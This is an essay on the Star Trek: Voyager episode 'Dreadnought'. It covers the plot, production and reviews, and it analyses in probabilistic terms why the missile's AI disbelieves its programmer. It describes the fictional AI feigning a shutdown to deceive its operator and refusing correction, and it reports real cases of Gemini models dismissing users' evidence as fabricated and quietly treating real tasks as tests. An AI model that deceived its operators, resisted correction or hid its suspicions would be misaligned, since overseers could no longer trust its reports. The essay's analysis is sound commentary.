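# "Dreadnought" (Star Trek: Voyager, 1996) and arguing with a weapon's AI

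## The episode and how it was made

"Dreadnought" is the seventeenth episode of the second season of *Star Trek: Voyager*, an American science fiction series that began in 1995 and ran for seven seasons. The network UPN first broadcast the episode on February 12, 1996. The engineer B'Elanna Torres tries to stop Dreadnought, a computer-guided missile that she reprogrammed years earlier and that is now flying towards the wrong planet. The missile's computer speaks in her voice, and Torres spends much of the episode arguing with it. She fails to talk it out of the attack and destroys it by cutting into its core with a phaser (a hand-held energy weapon).

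### The setting

The Federation, the union of planets to which Earth belongs, signed a peace treaty with the Cardassians, a militaristic neighboring state, that divided their disputed territory regardless of who lived there. The Maquis are armed rebels against that treaty, as Keith DeCandido's *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch* (2020) explains in its recap of the pilot episode. Torres is the engineer of a Maquis cell led by Chakotay. In the pilot, a Cardassian officer chases the cell's ship into the Badlands, a region of plasma storms, where a powerful alien known as the Caretaker seizes it and takes it across the galaxy to the Delta Quadrant. He does the same to Voyager, a ship of the Federation's Starfleet under Captain Kathryn Janeway. The Starfleet and Maquis crews are now about 70,000 light-years from home and have to make the journey of some 75 years together aboard Voyager.

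Torres, who is half human and half Klingon (a warrior species in the franchise), has trouble settling in at first. In the second episode she breaks the nose of Voyager's deputy chief engineer with a punch, and the security chief, Tuvok, wants to lock her up (DeCandido's entry on "Parallax", 2020). By "Dreadnought" she is the chief engineer. Jeri Taylor, one of the series' creators, described her as having traits she wishes she did not have, and said she keeps asking herself, "Why do I always make that same mistake?" The remark, quoted on the fan site TrekCore's *Behind the Scenes* page for the episode, suits a story in which one of her old mistakes returns.

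### Where the missile came from

The Cardassians built Dreadnought as a prototype for use against the Maquis. DeCandido's entry on "Dreadnought" (2020) gives the fullest account of its history. Dreadnought had extremely advanced tracking, weapons and navigation, and its warhead could destroy a moon. The Cardassians fired it at Chakotay's people. It got past all their defenses but failed to explode because its designers had given it an old kinetic detonator. According to Jim Wright's *Dreadnought* (1996), a long scene-by-scene recap and review, it bounced off the atmosphere of its target.

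Torres then got past its defenses, went aboard and spent weeks turning it against the Cardassians, who had built it. She replaced its AI with one that spoke in her own voice. She also added safeguards against tampering and designed it to withstand every Federation and Cardassian weapon she knew of. Its new target was a Cardassian fuel depot on Aschelan V, as Paul Campbell notes in his online episode guide, *Season 02 Star Trek Voyager*.

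She did all this without Chakotay's consent. At the first staff meeting about the missile, he covers for her by letting Janeway and the others believe that his whole cell sent it. Torres later admits the truth to Tom Paris, Voyager's pilot. When they found the missile, she had not known Chakotay for long and was not sure he would let her use it, so she went behind his back, certain that she was right. He told her quietly that he thought he had earned her trust. By then Dreadnought had flown into the Badlands and vanished. They both assumed that a plasma storm had destroyed it, and Torres was glad because she had come to regret the launch.

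B'Elanna Torres understands the missile best, but her own past work on it removed most of the ways to stop it and created nearly every obstacle in the plot.

### What happens

Voyager comes across the wreck of an automated ship whose hull should have been very hard to break. Torres and Chakotay recognize the energy signature of the missile that did it, which the Caretaker apparently took, as it did Voyager. Torres designed the missile to be hard to detect, and the crew sees through its false trails only because she knows what to look for. By the time Voyager finds it, the missile has detected the pursuit and is taking evasive action. Its targeting scanners are also on, although they should have stayed off until it approached Aschelan V, at the other end of the galaxy. A navigation fault has led it to mistake another planet for its target. The inhabitants of that planet, Rakosa V, have no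 part in any war with the Cardassians.

Janeway calls the planet's First Minister, Kellan, to warn him. He has already detected the missile and suspects that she sent it. Voyager has a bad name in the region, spread by the Kazon, a hostile people whom the crew has fought since the pilot. (A traitor on board, Michael Jonas, is meanwhile reporting to the Kazon about the missile. Nothing comes of it in this episode.)

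Torres beams over using Voyager's transporter. Her access codes still work, and after some effort she gets Dreadnought to accept that it is in the wrong place. It cancels the attack and stops. Back on Voyager, she, Janeway and Chakotay are discussing which parts to salvage when Paris reports that the missile has started up again. Dreadnought had faked the shutdown and is now heading for Rakosa V at warp 9, many times the speed of light. It will arrive in 51 hours, and the access codes no longer work.

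Janeway now fires photon torpedoes of a newer type than any Torres could have planned for, but they do no damage. Torres then remembers that a burst of tachyons (faster-than-light particles) should disrupt the missile while its defensive systems are active. Voyager draws its fire and sends the burst, but a surge of plasma comes back along the same path and knocks out most of the ship's propulsion, and the missile flies on. When Janeway reports this to Kellan, whose government expects two million deaths, he asks whether she has casualties, and she says there are a few injuries.

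Kellan organizes an evacuation and sends his fleet to meet the missile, though he and Janeway both doubt the fleet can stop it. While the ships are on their way, Torres and Ensign Harry Kim finally get her aboard through the missile's interference after repeated attempts. This time Dreadnought treats her as compromised and resists everything she does. When the Rakosans attack, the missile vaporizes three of the closest ships, and the others withdraw despite Voyager's help. Janeway urges Torres to come back, but Torres refuses, partly because the battle is keeping the computer busy and partly because she doubts she could get aboard a third time. Soon afterwards Dreadnought cuts off her communications and the transporter, and later her life support.

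Janeway's last resort is to blow up her own ship. Tim Lynch, in *Dreadnought* (1996), singles out for praise the short scene in which this plan is worked out. Janeway suggests setting off a large antimatter explosion directly in front of the missile. Chakotay answers that all their torpedoes together would not be enough, and Tuvok concludes that it would take a breach of the warp core, the reactor that drives the ship. Janeway tells Kellan what she intends, and he replies that Voyager does not deserve its reputation. The crew leaves in escape pods, but Tuvok insists on staying in case something happens to the captain, and the ship's doctor, a hologram, cannot leave. Janeway starts the self-destruct sequence and takes the helm herself.

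This plan doesn't depend on what Dreadnought believes. By now Torres has also stopped relying on persuasion alone. She starts an old Cardassian program still stored in the missile, which competes with her own program for control and gives her time to crawl into the engine core. There, short of breath, she fires her phaser into the shielding until the containment fails. Tuvok beams her out, the missile explodes before it reaches the planet, and Janeway cancels the self-destruct with less than a minute left. Torres has only minor burns.

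### Script, direction and performance

The sole writing credit belongs to Gary Holland, a vice president in Paramount's television advertising and promotion department rather than a member of the series' writing staff. DeCandido reports that Lisa Klink, a staff writer, gave the script an uncredited "page-one rewrite", the industry's term for starting again from the first page. Klink was new to the show. She had been an intern on *Deep Space Nine* and had written an episode for it, and one of its producers, Ira Steven Behr, recommended her to Taylor. It is hard to tell from these accounts how much of Holland's draft survived, so it would be unwise to credit either writer alone with how the missile thinks and talks.

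An earlier title was "Original Sin". The M0vie Blog's *Star Trek: Voyager – Dreadnought* connects it with what the reviewer sees as the episode's central theme, Torres as mother to a mechanical monster. The reviewer finds that theme a little uncomfortable because the franchise's male engineers never seem to have the same trouble. The title also fits a plainer reading, in which Torres's sin was to launch the weapon behind the back of a person who trusted her, and other people are about to suffer for it. Wright, who does not mention the title, sums up the story as "Sin, and redemption".

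LeVar Burton, who had played chief engineer Geordi La Forge in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, directed the episode. Roxann Dawson, then credited as Roxann Biggs-Dawson, plays Torres and voices the missile, for which she has a second credit as "Computer Voice". Majel Barrett is the voice of Voyager's computer, as she was throughout the franchise. The producers used an uncredited male actor for the old Cardassian program, although a woman, Judi Durand, already voiced Cardassian computers on *Deep Space Nine*. DeCandido attributes this to their wanting a voice that nobody could confuse with Dawson's. The missile's interior borrows its symbols and control panels from the Cardassian sets of *Deep Space Nine*.

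Dawson played both sides of the argument. Kenneth Biller, another of the show's writers, told the magazine *Cinefantastique* that the script had worried him because her being "in a room talking to herself for 45 minutes" was bound to get repetitive. He thought Klink's rewrite and the direction had solved the problem, but he complained that the effects made a horrible weapon look like "a little box floating around in space." Klink told the same magazine that the episode worked well in itself, but that the Cardassian missile was one more import from the Alpha Quadrant, and such imports were making the Delta Quadrant feel too familiar.

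### Reception

Reviewers in 1996 mostly liked the episode without getting excited about it. Lynch, a schoolteacher who reviewed the series online, gave it 7 out of 10 and called it "pleasant but uneventful". He thought almost any suspense series could have made this race against the clock, and he found little character work beyond Torres's guilt, though the last act and a half affected him despite himself. He also questioned why the Caretaker, who had been abducting ships in search of a biologically compatible mate, would take a missile with nobody on board, and why the abduction left everything in the missile working except its ability to tell where it was. He called this fault a plot convenience, and it is one, but the rest of the story depends on it because there would have been nothing to argue about if the missile had known its position.

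Jamahl Epsicokhan of Jammer's Reviews was less enthusiastic, giving the episode 2.5 stars out of 4. He called it a "routine hardware show" with some good ideas, such as a doomsday weapon that speaks in its programmer's voice, but a predictable ending. He liked Janeway's last conversation with Kellan, but found the long scenes inside the missile, where Torres tries to fool the computer with hypothetical games and paradoxes, increasingly tedious.

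Wright was the most favorable of the three. He gave the episode 7.75 out of 10 on his own page, though TrekToday's *Dreadnought*, an index of reviews, lists his rating as 3.5 out of 5, which is slightly lower. He found the missile "infuriating for all the right reasons" because Torres herself had made it more than a match for her. His complaints were about minor parts of the story, mainly the weekly appearances of Jonas and a subplot in which Paris turns up late and insubordinate for no visible reason. (Later episodes explain that Paris was putting on an act to expose the traitor.) Both Wright and Lynch objected that Janeway could set her ship to self-destruct alone. This had taken three officers on the original *Enterprise*, and Lynch pointed out that under Janeway's arrangement Starfleet could lose a ship because one captain had a breakdown.

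Later critics have been kinder. DeCandido gave the episode 9 out of 10 in 2020, which his overview of the season (2020) shows was his highest mark for that season, shared with four other episodes. Much of his praise is for Dawson's double performance and for dialogue in which the computer talks like a computer, repeating fixed phrases and going round in circles. He thinks these exchanges are much cleverer than the scenes in the original 1960s series where Captain Kirk talks a machine into breaking down, although Kirk's arguments worked and the ones here do not.

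In January 2020, Phil Pirrello ranked "Dreadnought" thirteenth in *The 15 greatest Star Trek: Voyager episodes, ranked*, published by SYFY Wire, the cable channel's news site. He noted that the episode consists of little more than one woman arguing with a machine, and counted the result among "the most harrowing scenes in all of Trek history." The same scenes bored Epsicokhan. The M0vie Blog's reviewer took a position between the two, finding the episode simplistic in places but efficient, and a much better version of "Prototype", from earlier that season, in which Torres repairs a robot and eventually has to destroy what she has made.

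## Why the missile does not believe its maker

### What has gone wrong with it

Dreadnought is still trying to destroy the fuel depot on Aschelan V, as Torres told it to, and as far as it knows, it has never changed targets. The story doesn't really support the several writers who describe it as a machine that lost its mind. Epsicokhan's *Dreadnought* has it going "berserk" and finding a new target, and Wright, in *Dreadnought*, calls it "a tad psycho". The franchise's official site lists it in *Times the Computer Went Bonkers*, along with Nomad, a murderous machine from the 1960s series.

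Three faults are easy to confuse here. A machine with a wrong goal pursues something its operator (the person entitled to give it orders, here Torres) never asked for. A machine with a wrong belief is mistaken about the facts, so it may do terrible damage even if its goal is right. A machine that refuses correction keeps its mistakes even when its operator points them out. AI researchers call the opposite quality corrigibility, a machine's readiness to let its operators correct it or shut it down.

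Dreadnought's goal is intact, but it mistakes Rakosa V for its target, Aschelan V. According to DeCandido's recap on Reactor, the two planets are similar enough for the computer to confuse them. If Dreadnought learned where it was, it would presumably break off the attack, since its orders don't mention Rakosa V, whereas a weapon whose goal was to kill as many people as possible would continue. Someone who knows better can normally correct such a mistake by pointing it out. Torres does so, but Dreadnought takes her correction as a sign that the enemy has compromised her.

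The missile's goal is intact only in the sense that it is still the one Torres gave it. She has long regretted the launch, and a missile that followed her present wishes would stop no matter which planet it was approaching.

### How it gets from her warning to a lie

When Torres first goes aboard, Dreadnought treats her as a returning user. It gives the date and time of her last visit and asks about her health, and she replies that she hasn't been sleeping well. She questions it about its mission, position and condition. Wright reports that it insists everything is working and on schedule. Torres tells it that it is in the Delta Quadrant and that the planet ahead is not its target.

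Dreadnought has to explain why Torres would say it is in the Delta Quadrant. She may be telling the truth, in which case something has moved the missile about 70,000 light-years. Or the Cardassians may have caught her and be forcing her to lie. That would not be unusual in a war, and the Cardassians have an obvious motive, since the missile is on its way to blow up their depot. According to TrekToday's *Retro Review*, Dreadnought concludes that the Cardassians must have coerced her because the odds of being in the Delta Quadrant are negligible.

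Torres's access codes don't help her here because they only show who she is, which Dreadnought doesn't doubt. She would have the same codes, voice and knowledge of the ship if she were under duress.

The episode doesn't spell out why Dreadnought pretends to agree instead of refusing, but the coercion hypothesis would make the pretense sensible. An open refusal would leave a skilled engineer on board with every reason to dismantle the missile, and if she really had captors, they might punish her for failing. If Dreadnought appears to give in, she goes home, so it feigns the shutdown and waits. Torres later asks why it waited, and The M0vie Blog's *Star Trek* review quotes the answer: "Course was resumed once your safe departure from this vessel was confirmed."

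The blog's reviewer takes this as a sign that the missile is emotionally attached to Torres and reluctant to hurt her. That is possible, but the missile's beliefs about whose side she is on offer a simpler explanation that covers more of what happens. During her second visit the missile gives her electric shocks, and she points out that it should have killed her with the first one if it thought she was a Cardassian agent. It replies, "Probability assessment indicates that you are being coerced by Cardassian forces." A hostage is still on the missile's side, so it has a reason to spare her. Later it works out that she now belongs to the Federation, which has a treaty with the Cardassians, so it reclassifies her as a spy and an enemy and then cuts off her life support. Affection alone would not easily explain that change. Lynch, in his *Dreadnought*, found this switch from coerced friend to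 willing turncoat "somewhat chilling".

On Voyager's bridge, after the missile has resumed its course, Torres insists to Janeway that she never taught it to lie. Dreadnought contradicts her, saying that she anticipated 37 possible security breaches and programmed all of them into the computer. According to TrekToday, one was that Torres herself might be compromised or go soft. Michelle Erica Green's 2004 review, also called *Dreadnought*, singles out this scene, in which Torres has to face "her own paranoia and ruthlessness" in front of Janeway and Chakotay.

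Reviewers differ slightly on how directly she caused the lie. Lynch says the missile lied because of instructions she had given it, and it reminded him a little of an episode of *The Next Generation* in which the android Data lies to Captain Picard on Picard's own earlier orders. Wright says Torres supplied the 37 breaches and the system adapted to situations as they came up. If Wright is right, her denial could be honest, because she may never have told the missile to deceive her, only built it to suspect her and left it free to choose deceit as a countermeasure. On either account, she built in the suspicion and made the deceit possible, and both can be explained without the machine having gone mad.

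### The reasoning in odds

The episode gives no figures, but we can illustrate the reasoning with invented ones. Suppose that, before Torres says anything, there is a 1 in a billion chance that something has carried the missile to the Delta Quadrant and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the Cardassians are forcing her to lie. Coercion then starts out a million times as likely as displacement.

Torres now says that the missile is in the Delta Quadrant. We can assume that she would certainly say this if it were true. If the Cardassians were forcing her, we can assume a 1 in 100 chance that they would pick this story, since they could also have her announce a ceasefire or a new target. Her statement is therefore 100 times more probable under displacement than under coercion, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Dividing the prior odds of a million to 1 by 100 leaves odds of 10,000 to 1 for coercion.

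Her word is some evidence, and the strangeness of her story helps her a little, because a liar would probably choose something easier to believe. But this isn't nearly enough to convince the missile. The table shows what happens if she then adds evidence of two different qualities. All the numbers are invented.

| What Dreadnought has to go on | Chance of the latest item if displaced | Chance of the latest item if coerced | Resulting odds |
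|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 1,000,000 to 1 for coercion |
| Torres's statement | certain | 1 in 100 | 10,000 to 1 for coercion |
| Her statement, plus evidence a captor could fake half the time | certain | 1 in 2 | 5,000 to 1 for coercion |
| Her statement, plus evidence a captor could fake once in a million | certain | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 to 1 for displacement |

Torres could not easily make up for weak evidence by bringing more of it, because the items would not be independent. A captor with the means to forge one star chart can forge fourteen. If each item did halve the odds independently, fourteen would be enough to tip the balance. But if "half the time" means a 1 in 2 chance that the captors have a good forger, fourteen charts are no stronger as evidence than one, and the odds stay at 5,000 to 1.

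Almost everything Torres can offer the missile is something captors could make her say, type in or hold up to a sensor. Pleading doesn't help, since a frightened hostage would plead just as hard. Her expertise counts against her, because she rebuilt this computer and nobody is better qualified to forge data that would fool it. To make coercion seem much less likely, she needs evidence that her supposed captors could hardly ever fake. The obvious source is the missile's own instruments, provided that she hasn't touched them.

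Torres might also have changed sides of her own accord, which makes her story even harder for Dreadnought to believe. If that has a 1 in 1,000 chance as well, and the same 1 in 100 chance that she would then tell this story, the odds against displacement to the Delta Quadrant double to 20,000 to 1. Dreadnought is also partly right about her, since she now serves on a Federation ship and no longer wants the attack to succeed.

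The weakest number is probably the 1 in a billion starting chance of displacement. If it were 1 in 100,000, Torres's statement alone would bring the odds to even. Voyager's crew would put it far higher, because they know that the Caretaker took ships from the Badlands, where the missile vanished. Dreadnought apparently doesn't know this, and it suspects the people who could tell it.

The same arithmetic explains how the feigned shutdown fools Torres. Dreadnought will stand down if she has convinced it, but also if she hasn't and it suspects her captors are watching. The likelihood ratio is 1, so she can't tell from the shutdown whether she has succeeded.

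### The damaged navigation files

The missile's own instruments would be the obvious way to establish where it is, but its location sensors don't work. Lynch objected that everything else aboard works, and that Voyager and the Maquis ship kept their location sensors despite much worse damage in the same abduction.

The episode partly explains why Dreadnought doesn't believe Torres. DeCandido reports that she finds damage to the navigation systems, probably from the abduction, and that this explains why Dreadnought won't accept its new position. In a hypothetical game that Torres sets up on her second visit, Dreadnought itself names "damaged or missing files" as a possible cause of a serious navigation error. A single error about position leads to the early activation of the targeting scanners, the mistaken planet and the disbelief, so the writers needed only one piece of damage to explain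 all three.

This doesn't fully answer Lynch, because the abduction damaged those files but spared the engines, the weapons and the voice. Given that damage, though, the missile's stubbornness makes sense. Torres's word alone can't overcome the odds, and the missile lacks a correct position reading, the one thing that might.

Dreadnought's reasoning still has a gap. Torres tells it that it is in the Delta Quadrant and that this is the wrong planet, and the second claim could be true without the first. A navigation fault after a trip through plasma storms is much more likely than 1 in a billion. Suppose the chance of a fault leading it to the wrong planet is 1 in 1,000, the same as the chance of coercion. "Wrong planet" is also a very tempting lie for captors, so suppose they would choose it half the time. The odds are then 2 to 1 that she is telling the truth about the planet, though this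 ignores the resemblance between the two planets and the missile's report that all its systems are fine, both of which would lower those odds. Dreadnought could still think the Delta Quadrant story absurd and have serious doubts about its target. Whether it should attack with such doubts is a separate question from what it should believe.

### A real case: Gemini 3 and the date

Something similar happened in November 2025, over a much smaller matter, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Gemini 3, then Google's newest model, and couldn't get it to accept what year it was. The blog post *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reprints his account, in which the model rejects the year 2025 and comes up with one theory after another about how he is trying to fool it. When he gave it articles and images, it accused him of faking them with generative AI and explained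 what the "dead giveaways" were in real Wikipedia entries. When he showed it image search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as proof that an AI had generated them.

The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) adds that the model thought it was still 2024. Karpathy mentions two things that help explain why it didn't believe him. He thought he might have been given an earlier version with an outdated system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), and he had forgotten to turn on the model's Google Search tool. Once he did, it searched the internet and concluded that he had been right.

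Every article came from Karpathy, the person the model suspected of tricking it. The search results may have contained much the same information, but the model had fetched them itself, and a prankster can paste in a fake article far more easily than he can tamper with Google.

A stale prompt can't be the whole explanation, because other users had similar trouble after the release. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair (2025) describes asking the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, November 18, 2025, but the model's reasoning treated the situation as a "purely fictional scenario", and it returned its edits without mentioning this. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a post on Google's developer forum, describes an earlier model attributing the 2025 dates in a user's files to a faulty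 system clock. When he asked about this, the reply included an apology for its "complete error" but still described April 3, 2025 as only about a year away. Nothing suggests that either model meant to deceive anyone, but a user who saw only the polite answer would have been as badly informed as Torres was by the shutdown.

The causes are probably different from Dreadnought's. A missile has good reason to think it extremely unlikely that it has crossed most of the galaxy. A language model has no comparable reason to doubt the date, since people always use it after its training data ends, often by a year or more. It simply started with a poor estimate of the odds. Blair suspects that Google trained the model so heavily on tests that it now sees tests everywhere. A commenter on a later post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), wondered whether the cause was training against prompt injection,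 in which an attacker plants text to make a model misbehave, often by getting it to believe strange things about its situation. That would be quite close to the case of Torres and her 37 breaches, but it is only a guess.

Gemini 3 also treated Karpathy as the trickster, whereas Dreadnought at first treated Torres as a victim. Unlike Dreadnought, the model had no warhead and no mission to protect. Karpathy could switch on a setting that let the model check his claims, while Dreadnought's means of checking was broken.

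Even a working search tool has limits. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes Gemini 3 in February 2026, with search turned on, reasoning that news reports from that year were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing it. The model still reached a reasonable answer nearly every time. Search results are strong evidence that a user isn't playing a joke, but much weaker evidence against a test in which the tester controls everything the model sees, including those results.

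## What Torres argues, and what stops the missile

Torres has no reliable position reading to show Dreadnought, so on her second visit she has to argue from what it already believes. Before she goes, Kim tries to cheer her up by betting that the missile doesn't spend much time worrying about what it could have done differently. He means that she should stop blaming herself, but he has also described her problem, since she needs the missile to reconsider.

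Wright's recap is the fullest account of this visit, but some of its dialogue is probably approximate. He warns that he usually watches an episode no more than twice and that his recap is as much a retelling as a review.

### "You should have killed me"

Torres's first argument is the one about the electric shocks: Dreadnought didn't kill her with the first, so she can't be a Cardassian agent.

Dreadnought can accept all of this, including the conclusion, but it rejects Torres's unstated assumption that anyone who isn't an agent must be telling the truth. Under the coercion hypothesis she is a hostage, and a hostage might also lie. She has proved something the missile already believed, so it carries on as before.

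Even if the argument had worked, it would not have achieved much, because the missile's restraint shows what it thinks of Torres and has no bearing on where it is. She has also agreed that a real agent ought to die at once, which is risky to tell a machine that is still deciding whether she is one.

Meanwhile she keeps trying to get control of the systems by hand, and for a while this seems to go better. One workaround goes so smoothly that she remarks, "Somehow I expected you to put up more of a fight." As Wright tells it, Dreadnought has fooled her for a second time by letting her think she was winning, while it rerouted its systems and doubled the security she thought she was getting through. She reports this to Voyager just before the missile cuts her communications.

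### The hypothetical game

Torres then reminds Dreadnought of the hypothetical games they used to play and asks it to assume that everything she has told it is true. It hedges before replying, "Assumption entered." She adds a few more assumptions and asks what could cause such a serious navigation error. It suggests damaged or missing files.

This is reasoning from a supposition. You assume A, show that B follows, and conclude "if A, then B" without asserting A. Someone who is certain that A is false can agree with every step, just as a chess player can work out her reply to a move she doesn't expect.

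Torres gets further by asking the missile what would follow if it were in the Delta Quadrant than she did by insisting that it was. The missile has already decided that her captors are telling her what to say, so it doesn't believe her claims, but it can reason through the hypothetical itself without trusting her.

For the same reason, the game doesn't make Dreadnought change course. It has granted that *if* it is in the Delta Quadrant, its files may be damaged. But it still has no reason to think it *is* there, so it still believes everything it believed before.

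Torres could have taken this further, because Dreadnought might be able to check the state of the files without her. Intact files would count heavily against her story. Damaged files would make it more likely but would not prove it, since files can be damaged in other ways, and a suspicious computer could blame the engineer who has been pulling at its circuits. This was still probably her best opening, because it gave the missile something to investigate other than her honesty. Neither Wright nor DeCandido describes the missile checking its files.

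Torres learns from the game that the missile has a file she has never seen before. She notices it when she asks for a directory of the files, and then the list disappears. The file is Cardassian and older than her own work on the missile.

### From hostage to spy

The list disappears because Dreadnought has decided that Torres is a spy, and it cuts off her life support. In Wright's loose paraphrase, it decides this because she is part of the Federation, which is allied with the Cardassians by treaty. The missile has slowed below light speed for its final approach and is minutes from the planet.

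Dreadnought's argument is poor, although both of its premises are true. Torres serves on a Federation ship, and the Federation has a treaty with the Cardassians. But a peace treaty isn't an alliance, and serving one party to it doesn't make someone a spy for the other. The argument would look more reasonable to the Maquis, who took up arms because of that treaty, and an angry member of the Maquis wrote Dreadnought's program.

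It's less clear how the missile learned who she works for. A commenter on Epsicokhan's review sarcastically suggests that it might have guessed from her Starfleet uniform.

Whatever the source, Dreadnought has changed its mind for the first time in the visit, and for the worse. It now treats Torres as a spy, which puts her under the rule she endorsed at the start, and it tries to kill her, though by suffocation.

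### The rival program

Torres now tries to set a second program against Dreadnought. She believes the unfamiliar file is the missile's original control program, which she replaced years ago but evidently never erased. Running out of air, she accesses the file and starts the program. It immediately tries to take over the missile, and her own program resists. The two exchange alerts about viruses and countermeasures in calm voices, one a male Cardassian's and the other hers. TrekCore's *Dreadnought Synopsis*, which comes from the franchise's official site, describes the two programs as quarreling.

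Lynch calls this "creating an identity crisis" and is reminded of Captain Kirk talking computers to death. The comparison only partly fits, because Dreadnought never seems to wonder which of the two programs it is. It treats the other one as an infection, fights it and wins. Torres has only just crawled into the engine core when Dreadnought announces, in her voice, that the virus is gone.

Starting the old program also makes Torres look guiltier. Dreadnought has just accused her of spying for the Cardassians, and now she is trying to hand the missile back to Cardassian software. But what Dreadnought thinks of her no longer matters much, because she only needs a distraction. While the two programs fight, the panel to the engine core becomes accessible.

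Torres probably would not have got that far without talking to Dreadnought. The game led her to ask for the directory, where she found the file, and Dreadnought left the air on while it believed she was a hostage. But nothing she said made it turn away from Rakosa V.

### The argument from self-sacrifice

Late in the visit, Dreadnought notices that Torres is accessing the detonation circuit and infers that she means to set off the warhead before it reaches the target. She replies that this wouldn't make much sense: "I'd be killing myself in the process" (quoted in The M0vie Blog's review).

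Torres argues that an early explosion would kill her, that nobody would choose that, and that she therefore can't be planning one. The second premise is false, and the missile's suspicion is correct, because she is planning to detonate it early. She is now trying to mislead Dreadnought, which refused to believe her earlier when she was telling the truth.

According to DeCandido, the missile then re-examines the facts and decides that the Cardassians have not turned Torres, because she is willing to sacrifice herself. She had argued that she couldn't mean to blow up the missile because the explosion would kill her. If DeCandido is right, once she clearly does mean to, the same fact becomes evidence that she is sincere. It is better evidence than anything she has said, because few people would die to keep up a lie. It isn't conclusive, though, since her captors could be threatening somebody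 she loves, or she could be an agent devoted enough to die for a fuel depot.

The other reviewers don't mention this acquittal. Lynch says the missile concludes that Torres changed sides willingly. Wright says it tries to reason and negotiate with her to the end and suggests that she will fail. The reviewers may be describing different moments. The conclusion Lynch reports sounds like the earlier reclassification, and a missile that had cleared Torres could still try to talk her out of destroying it.

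Even if DeCandido is right, clearing Torres of treason doesn't establish where the missile is. An honest engineer can be mistaken or deceived, and her claim is still extraordinary. In his recap, the missile changes its mind about Torres, but she still has to destroy it.

### The phaser

Lynch wonders why Torres doesn't finish the early detonation, since he saw no real sign that Dreadnought had blocked it. It's a fair question, and the other reviewers don't answer it. Instead, Torres lies on her back in the engine core, struggling to breathe, and fires her phaser into the shielding.

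Kim gets through the interference and locks the transporter onto Torres. Janeway orders her to leave, but Torres argues that she now has a real chance of succeeding, and Janeway lets her stay. The missile keeps talking. Torres, gasping, tells it that back when they spent all that time together, nobody would have thought they would end up trying to kill each other. Then the containment field fails, and Tuvok beams her out before Dreadnought explodes.

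### Three other ways to argue with a machine

Captain Kirk usually defeated a machine by showing it that it had broken its own rules. In "The Changeling" (1967), Nomad is a space probe that destroys whatever it finds imperfect. It spares Kirk only because it mistakes him for the man who built it. Kirk tells it that its creator is dead, that it confused the two men, and that it failed to notice the mistake. By its own standard, it is therefore imperfect and should destroy itself. Nomad can't cope with this, and Kirk and Spock just manage to beam it into space before it explodes.

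"The Ultimate Computer" (1968) is closer to Torres's situation. The computer M-5, which is running Kirk's ship, attacks other Federation ships during a war game and kills everyone aboard one of them. Its inventor, Richard Daystrom, who built it using patterns from his own mind, pleads with it without success. Kirk then gets it to state that murder is wrong and that the penalty is death, and has it scan the wrecked ship for life. It finds none and condemns itself. Siskoid's capsule review *493. Dreadnought* (2008) describes the *Voyager* episode as this story plus "Final Mission", an episode of *The Next Generation*. The strongest resemblance is between Daystrom and Torres, who each put something of themselves into a machine and then can't persuade it.

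Kirk's method works only if the machine accepts both a rule and the facts that show it has broken the rule. Nomad takes Kirk's word about its creator, and M-5 checks the dead ship with its own sensors. Torres has a rule to appeal to, because Dreadnought's orders are to destroy Aschelan V and it is about to destroy something else. Dreadnought would presumably agree that it shouldn't attack the wrong planet, but it denies that it is doing so. Unlike Nomad with Kirk, it suspects that someone is forcing Torres to say what she says.

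John Carpenter's film *Dark Star* (1974) also has a talking bomb. When the missile first addresses Voyager, Paris mutters, "When a bomb starts talking about itself in the third person, I get worried." Lynch wonders whether Paris had just seen the film. Two readers of Epsicokhan's review also noticed the likeness, and one called the episode a "rip off".

In the film, a bomb gets stuck in its ship's bomb bay and refuses to cancel its countdown. An officer named Doolittle goes outside in a spacesuit to teach it philosophy. He gets it to admit that it knows the outside world only through its senses and can't prove they are reliable. The order to explode also came through its senses, so it might be false. The bomb withdraws to think about this. But Doolittle has given it a reason to doubt everything, including the crew, so when one of them later tells it to disarm, it dismisses him as "false data".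 It concludes that nothing exists except itself, and it explodes because exploding is its only purpose.

Torres asks for much less than Doolittle does. She wants Dreadnought to doubt one reading, for one specific reason, and to keep trusting its other instruments. Doolittle's argument might have shaken Dreadnought's confidence in its position, but it would also have given the missile another reason to ignore Torres and left it with only its orders to go on.

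*Voyager* told a similar story in "Warhead" (1999). The crew finds a device with an artificial mind that can't remember what it is, and Kim persuades Janeway to bring it aboard. It turns out to be a weapon, and it takes over the program of the ship's holographic doctor and forces the crew to carry it towards its target. Its recovered memories show that its makers launched it by mistake and tried to recall it, and that the war is over. The weapon suspects a trick, as Dreadnought did, but Kim eventually gets it to accept the evidence.

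In "Warhead", Kim's claim that the war is over is much less strange than Torres's story, since wars end all the time. His evidence also comes from the weapon's own memory, whereas Dreadnought's memory is damaged. But Kim's success is only partial. The weapon can't get the other missiles from the same mistaken launch to turn back, so it joins them and blows itself up along with them.

### Clever or tedious?

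DeCandido's favorite part of the dialogue is the fight between the two programs, in which both use the same stock phrases to assert control. He thinks the writers understood "the binary nature of computers" much better than those who wrote Kirk's arguments. The praise is deserved, but the reason is odd, because Nomad is the binary machine. It treats everything as either perfect or fit only for destruction, so a single contradiction can defeat it. Dreadnought is much harder to beat in an argument because it talks about probabilities and, when Torres offers it only two categories, has a third, the hostage.

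Epsicokhan, who found these scenes tedious, also thinks the final solution lacks punch. He has a point about the ending. The game does lead to the solution, but only through a file that happens to be in a directory, and a viewer who has been following the logic may feel cheated when Torres draws a phaser. His phrase "paradoxical puzzles" is less fair, at least to the hypothetical game, which contains no paradox. The missile follows the game's ordinary reasoning correctly and then doesn't act on the conclusion.

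These scenes must frustrate viewers who expect Torres to find the winning argument, because each one ends with another refusal. They are more rewarding for anyone curious about how the missile will fit her next statement into what it already believes. Epsicokhan's readers disagreed about them. One thought the dialogue more than made up for the sluggish action, and another was reminded of the film *WarGames* and said the conversations were what mattered. A third felt that Torres had missed several good chances to hit the "stuck-up missile" with a wrench, which is close to how she finally beats it.

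## Should a machine obey an operator it distrusts?

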